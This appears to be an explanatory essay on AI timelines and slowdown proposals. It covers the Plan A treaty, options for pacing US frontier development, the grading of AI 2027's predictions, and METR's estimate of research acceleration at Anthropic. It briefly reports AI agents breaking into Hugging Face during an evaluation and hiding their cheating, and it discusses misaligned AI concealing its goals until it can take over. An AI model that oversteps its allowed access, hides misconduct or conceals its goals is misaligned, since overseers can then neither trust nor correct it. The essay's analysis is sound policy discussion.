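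In this story, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if there is no deal. Kokotajlo wants a delay much longer than a few months because a misaligned AI may hide its goals until it no longer needs to, so researchers can't rely on quick feedback to reveal their mistakes. Developers may also have to stop and restart training several times. He doubts that even a decade would be enough for human researchers alone, but he thinks a billion trustworthy expert-level AIs running at 100 times human speed could plausibly solve alignment in a few years.

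Waiting much longer is dangerous too. Arms treaties break down, as when Russia and the United States let New START, their last nuclear arms treaty, expire in 2026. A secret project could use the missing 1.5% of chips, and better algorithms will eventually let people train dangerous models on ordinary research computers. In a discussion of Mowshowitz's post, a member of the plan's team gave a 10% chance that a covert project would match top human experts undetected before 2040, and about a 50% chance that the deal would collapse or badly weaken by then. The team would still extend the pause if alignment remained unsolved.

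In the plan, life still changes extremely fast during the slowdown. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have jobs. Governments limit economic growth to one doubling a year, and the United States pays everyone a dividend that rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. Mowshowitz and others who take the plan seriously think this part is too optimistic, but the case for a treaty doesn't depend on it.

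### What happens if the deal fails

The plan stops dangerous software progress but lets countries keep building data centers. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares this to halting a fire outside a city while filling the city with dry wood. Total computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. By the team's own estimate, each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033 (5² = 25 times faster) and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040 (5⁴ = 625 times faster). This is a serious objection, given a 50% chance that the deal fails or badly weakens.

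To guard against cheating on a deal between the United States and China, Kokotajlo and his colleagues propose mutually assured compute destruction. Each country would build new data centers within its rival's reach, the United States in Mongolia and China in Canada, and the chips would stop working unless the rival kept sending permission. If one side cheated, the other would destroy its new data centers, which should return both countries to roughly where they were before the deal.

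Forethought doubts that either country would destroy the other's data centers if the other cheated. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps each side from attacking. Here the same fear would discourage the attack that the plan needs. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centers, China would lose its own as well. It would also fall further behind, since its computing power would drop from about one half of the American level to one tenth. To prevent a quick rebuild, the two countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. A government that hesitated for even a few days might act too late.

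Forethought suggests doing the reverse at first, by halting new data centers and chip factories and letting software improve slowly. The drawback is that large models that reason in readable language may be safer than smaller, more efficient ones that don't. But countries could add chips later if software turned out to be too risky, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy a huge stockpile. That seems a good reason to start with Forethought's version. Forethought isn't sure which version is safer, but it supports the basic idea of a slowdown.

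### Other objections

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for having detailed rules for destroying data centers but almost none for settling disagreements before that point. In one scene, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after release. American regulators want to ban the technique and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until they agree. Governments might not put their economies at a rival's mercy on those terms. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, but experts would probably disagree about whether an intelligence explosion had started. The team replied that it had debated how much structure to add, that it would welcome a better procedure, and that even this loose arrangement would improve on an unregulated race. The arrangement may be an improvement, but governments would still have to agree to it.

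The critic also doubts that China would want such an invasive deal. China trails by about eight months in AI but leads in batteries, robots, electricity and much else, and it may not believe it's about to lose. The team conceded that this would weaken China's motive, but said it would make the United States keener on a deal. The two games above share this weakness, because China's weak bargaining position depends on the United States keeping its lead.

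Privacy is harder to fix. Inspectors could read what passes through the data centers, and in the scenario nearly all business, politics and engineering depends on AI. The plan caps the computing power for AI services that keep no record of what users ask, and it bans new advanced models that people can download and run themselves. The team answered that surveillance would be worse under most alternatives, and that the plan would still work if it dropped the ban and allowed much more private use. The team didn't explain how to stop a government from dropping the privacy rules later.

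Domestic politics gets little attention in the scenario. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that an American president can't simply command private laboratories, Congress and the courts. One reader of the announcement wondered why a government that thought AI companies were so dangerous wouldn't just take them over. Kokotajlo told Axios that it's still worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen. He and his colleagues put the chance of something like Plan A at 5–20%. Even if it happens, he thinks there is about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

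Some people want to go further and shut down frontier AI development. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that limits on data centers won't help if researchers publish an algorithm that makes superintelligence possible on modest hardware. The commenter wanted to restrict the spread of new AI research, almost the opposite of Plan A's transparency. Someone from the team's side replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. The team includes a shutdown in the scenario as "Plan S" and says it might be better than Plan A.

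The biggest disagreement is over whether superintelligence is coming at all. Mowshowitz, who takes the plan seriously without endorsing it, says that people who don't expect superintelligence soon should oppose any plan like this one. Its drawbacks are very large if AI remains an ordinary technology.

### Slowing down at home first

Kokotajlo soon had a regret about Plan A. He told Lawfare in August that almost nothing important happens in the scenario until the deal with China, although serious regulation at home would probably make a deal more likely. In July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing AI development. The group spent most of a week on a response, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, and published it on August 5. It has four options:

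| Option | Rule | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | All computing power goes to serving outside customers | Companies could stockpile training data for later |
| Compute shares | At least 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | Buys most of its time early, when the risk is lower |
| Older models only | AI research may use only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
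| Risk limit | Outside assessors hold each company below a set level of risk | Companies will press the assessors, and governments could abuse the system |

The safety share relies on companies publishing their results, because regulators can't easily tell safety research from work that makes models more capable. A company that used the share to improve its models would do all the work and then give the results to its competitors. The group would start the share at about 5%, so little would be lost if companies misused it, and raise it once the rules worked.

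The group thinks a risk limit would be best if regulators could run it well. It would reward companies for choosing safer designs, even inefficient ones, and let them move faster when they had good evidence of safety. The group's example assumes that an unrestricted period between automated coding and expert-level AI would last 18 months and carry a 75% chance of AI takeover. Regulation might cut this to about 40%, which the group converts to a limit of roughly 1% a month for each of three companies. Over 18 months, that limit would allow a total risk of about 42% (1 − 0.99⁵⁴). If regulation stretched the period to 30 months, the same limit would allow about 60%, so it would have to fall as the period got longer to keep the total near 40%. The group calls the risk in its example enormously high by the standards of other industries. US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic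 failure per flight-hour.

Everyone on the team wants strict limits in place by the time AI can fully automate coding. They disagree on whether to impose those limits now, but they all support trying milder ones immediately.

Kokotajlo took two of these ideas to a Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026. The hearing followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified that about 700 agents took part and spent days trying to hide their cheating on the test (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Kokotajlo first asked for much more transparency. He said there had been several such incidents but METR could investigate only one, with six days on OpenAI's premises (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

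His second request was to move computing power away from the race to automate AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested cutting that share to, for example, 10%. The rest could go to customers and safety research. This is looser than the August proposal, which leaves only 5% for making models more capable. He also suggested testing whether companies keep their promises to slow down by checking whether their progress toward automating research visibly slows.

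The senators split over China. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that a government that tightly controls the internet would let AI agents operate unchecked. The AI Futures Project had answered Ernst's objection in August, arguing that Chinese companies rely heavily on American models and algorithms, so slowing the United States would slow China too. It estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, and said those companies could speed up again if China came close to taking the lead. This argument supports a temporary slowdown, but a decade-long one would still need China's agreement.

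## Predictions checked against events, and how the timelines moved

By early 2026, the AI Futures Project could compare AI 2027 with most of a year of events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) gave each numerical prediction a pace score, where 100% means that reality moved as fast as the scenario and 50% means half as fast. They put overall progress at about 65% and judged most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 to be on schedule.

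### Grading the scenario

AI 2027 was close on revenue but much too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs.

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The team also thought it most likely that no leading company had done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. But Lifland and Kokotajlo were very unsure of this because companies disclose so little about training.

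The score for time horizons depends on the baseline. METR's 80% time horizon for coding grew at 1.04 times the pace in a typical simulation where events move as fast as in AI 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace in the faulty graph that Lifland had apologized for. Judged by that graph, AI would be well behind schedule.

The overall score also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged across categories of prediction and got 58–66%, depending on the method. Across individual predictions, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. Suppose a scenario contains ten predictions about computing power, all exactly on pace, and one about research speed that scores 17%. The average prediction scores 92%, but the average category scores only 59%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category, which seems right, since a topic doesn't become more important because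 a scenario contains more predictions about it.

Uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up AI research, scored 17%. A critic argued that this was the most important number in the forecast, because the intelligence explosion depends on it, and that the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data center construction. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the score was low mainly because they had revised their estimate of the starting point. Suppose they had thought in April 2025 that AI made research 1.2 times as fast, and predicted 1.4. If they later decide that the true figures were 1.05 at the start and 1.25 at the end, uplift has risen by the predicted 0.2, but measured from the original 1.2 it has made only a quarter of the predicted increase.

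Kokotajlo added that AI companies' revenue had since passed the scenario's figures, and that revenue is closely tied to what AI can do in the real world. His explanation of the 17% is convincing, but his argument about revenue is weaker because customers can pay a lot for AI that does little to speed up research.

If progress had continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff that AI 2027 places in 2027 would have run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff, the team moved those dates to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

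By July 2026 the team thought the pace was more like 75%, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70–90%. Some of the increase may be because the AI Futures Project dropped several old predictions from the evaluation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, on which progress had been surprisingly slow.

The August review also covered the scenario's account of 2026. The early part, about coding automation, had held up very well. The middle part, in which China merges its companies' research and makes AI a national priority, apparently hadn't happened, but the best Chinese models were about seven months behind, close to the six months in the story. The team also doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI were as secure as the fictional OpenBrain. Its biggest numerical error was about how much the public would care about AI. The survey it had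 used to measure this showed no increase, though the team suspected it had chosen a poor measure.

### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2028 before AI 2027 was published. He pointed this out in a comment on *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, correcting the claim that events since publication had caused the change. People often read AI 2027 as a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027, which makes the later revisions look larger than they were.

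Their timelines did get longer in 2025. The AI Futures Model's dates that December were three to five years later, mainly because the team now expected AI to speed up research less in the years before it could fully automate coding. The new model's coding milestone is the Automated Coder (AC), the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It is slightly easier to reach than the superhuman coder in the 2025 forecasts. The table also includes the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), the point at which a company would rather rely wholly on automated researchers than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

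| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Halstead's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | – | 2030 | – |
| January 2026 | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| August 2026 | SAR | End of 2028 | – | – |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

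During 2025, Lifland pushed his median estimate back by about two years, even though the milestone had become easier. At publication, Kokotajlo expected AGI by 2028, but by January 2026 he didn't expect even automated coding until late 2029.

The AI Futures Model originally based its coding forecast on METR's time horizons. It tracks effective compute, which combines the computing power used for training with improvements in software. The team chose a time horizon that an Automated Coder would need, then estimated how much effective compute would be needed to reach that horizon.

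In April 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved both medians about a year and a half earlier. METR had revised its measurements, and new models had kept up the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also cut the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. That change removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at his new rate.

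By August the team had added two more methods, because nobody knew what time horizon corresponds to full coding automation, or whether any finite one does. The method it preferred uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so the forecasters extrapolate uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus 1. That quantity must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. His overall median was earlier because the full model lets the growth speed up.

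Kokotajlo's starting figure, the current uplift from AI, is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 4. With Kokotajlo's other numbers unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 moves the date to about May 2029, and an uplift of 4 moves it to about September 2027.

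The other new method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. It gave similar dates to the uplift and time-horizon methods, which Kokotajlo found somewhat reassuring. But the forecasters chose the inputs for all three methods and acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views. Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing his inputs.

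In August the group also specified that its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown, which its earlier forecasts had left ambiguous. Lifland remained much less certain than Kokotajlo. He gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder wouldn't arrive until after October 2070, while Kokotajlo's equivalent date was April 2030. Kokotajlo's median for SAR was the end of 2028, which was also the 50% date he gave senators in September.

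### METR's study of Anthropic

These forecasts lasted less than three months. On November 5, 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

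METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It said a figure near 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising. The estimate rests largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

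METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. They thought other factors had probably played a larger role in late 2025.

Outsiders can't properly check the 80% figure. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, had removed most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. METR added that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. The published benchmark data are also less clear without Anthropic's unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating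 Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that data from the public models alone could fit a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model, followed by progress at the old rate.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which the company meets when progress is twice as fast as before and AI is plausibly the cause. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't part of the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, though the company had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

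### The November forecast

Five days after METR published its assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used it to revise their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They estimated that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. A pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above the old rate of 1, and adding 80% of that increase, about 0.7, to the old rate also gives 1.7. By their estimate, this put the real world five months ahead of AI 2027.

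They hadn't expected this. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the team's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. They all now expected a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, would arrive before 2028. They called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because companies weren't on track to align a SAR.

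The team used several methods to date SAR:

| Method | Forecast for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in research taste, the judgment to choose good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
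| Keep only the AI Futures Model simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

To get the February date, the team ran simulations with different assumptions and kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. AI improves unusually fast in these simulations, so they reach SAR early. This method makes sense if the model is sound and the world is one of its rare cases. But the model gave that speedup only a 4% chance, so the model or the measurement may instead be wrong. The team looked for mistakes in the model but reached no firm conclusions. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 times in May 2026, the forecast moved later.

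The result depends heavily on the 1.7, which is a rough number. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's overall pace was as low as 1.3 times the old one, and with that figure the same calculation gives an AI speedup of about 1.24. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year. Several of the other methods also rely on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

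### Was AI really the cause?

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that doubling the pace of AI progress requires much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Training compute is growing at roughly its old rate, so software has to improve about 2 to 3 times as fast to make up the difference. Software progress depends on both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, software progress grows only with the square root of researcher speed, so researchers must work 4 to 9 times as fast. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate to perhaps 10 times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic staff reported in informal polls.

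Karthik Tadepalli, who at first largely endorsed METR's findings, doubts that the polls mean much. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) calculates that if AI made Anthropic's researchers even 7 times as fast, the company would rather fire 98% of them than give up its best models. His figure fits a rule in which working 7 times as fast is worth having 7² = 49 times as many people, because larger teams work less efficiently. He suspects that Anthropic's researchers wouldn't accept that trade. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, they estimated that the median researcher would give up 40% of headcount to use the newest models. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speedup of only about 1.3 times.

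Tadepalli is probably right that people exaggerate when they report their own speedups. Greenblatt had already argued in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that even a fourfold speedup was very unlikely. But the OpenAI figure is a poor substitute, partly because it describes a different company. OpenAI also asked researchers to compare its newest models with GPT-5.2, an older model that was already useful, so their answers leave out any speedup from GPT-5.2 itself.

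Tadepalli's argument about computing power is stronger. METR ruled out training compute as the main explanation for the acceleration, but not the compute Anthropic uses for experiments. When researchers become more productive, a sensible company gives them more chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli used one of Greenblatt's models to estimate that doubling the growth of experimental compute would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. He expects the added experimental compute to explain about as much of the acceleration as AI does. If so, AI's share would be well below 80%, and the team's estimate of 1.7 would be too high.

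Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind, whose latest Gemini models have caught up on public benchmarks. If faster research depended mainly on better internal models, DeepMind should have fallen further behind OpenAI and Anthropic. He concedes that a gap probably remains between the companies' internal models.

METR studied only AI research. Even if AI caused the whole acceleration, a SAR might still need years to learn other kinds of expert work, because data from outside AI research can be slow to collect. In the AI Futures Model, the step from SAR to TED-AI consists of more AI research, so faster research automatically brings TED-AI closer. People with long timelines usually dispute this step, and Tadepalli notes that METR's findings give them no reason to change their minds about it.

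Tom Davidson's simple model of the feedback loop also gave the team a date in 2027. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) moved strongly toward expecting automated AI research soon but only moderately toward expecting an intelligence explosion afterward. He thinks a doubling driven by extra labor rules out the most extreme claims about computing bottlenecks, though bottlenecks could still appear later. If Tadepalli is right about experimental compute, the doubling is weaker evidence against bottlenecks than Davidson assumes.

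In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts more of the team's case than Tadepalli does. He still puts the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50%, though "not so far under", and would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to SAR had arrived by the end of 2028. He thinks many people should have shortened their timelines months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing rapid internal progress, and that some are now overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the default. Small errors in measuring an exponential trend can move the projected date a lot, so he wants plans that would work whether SAR arrives in 2027 or later.
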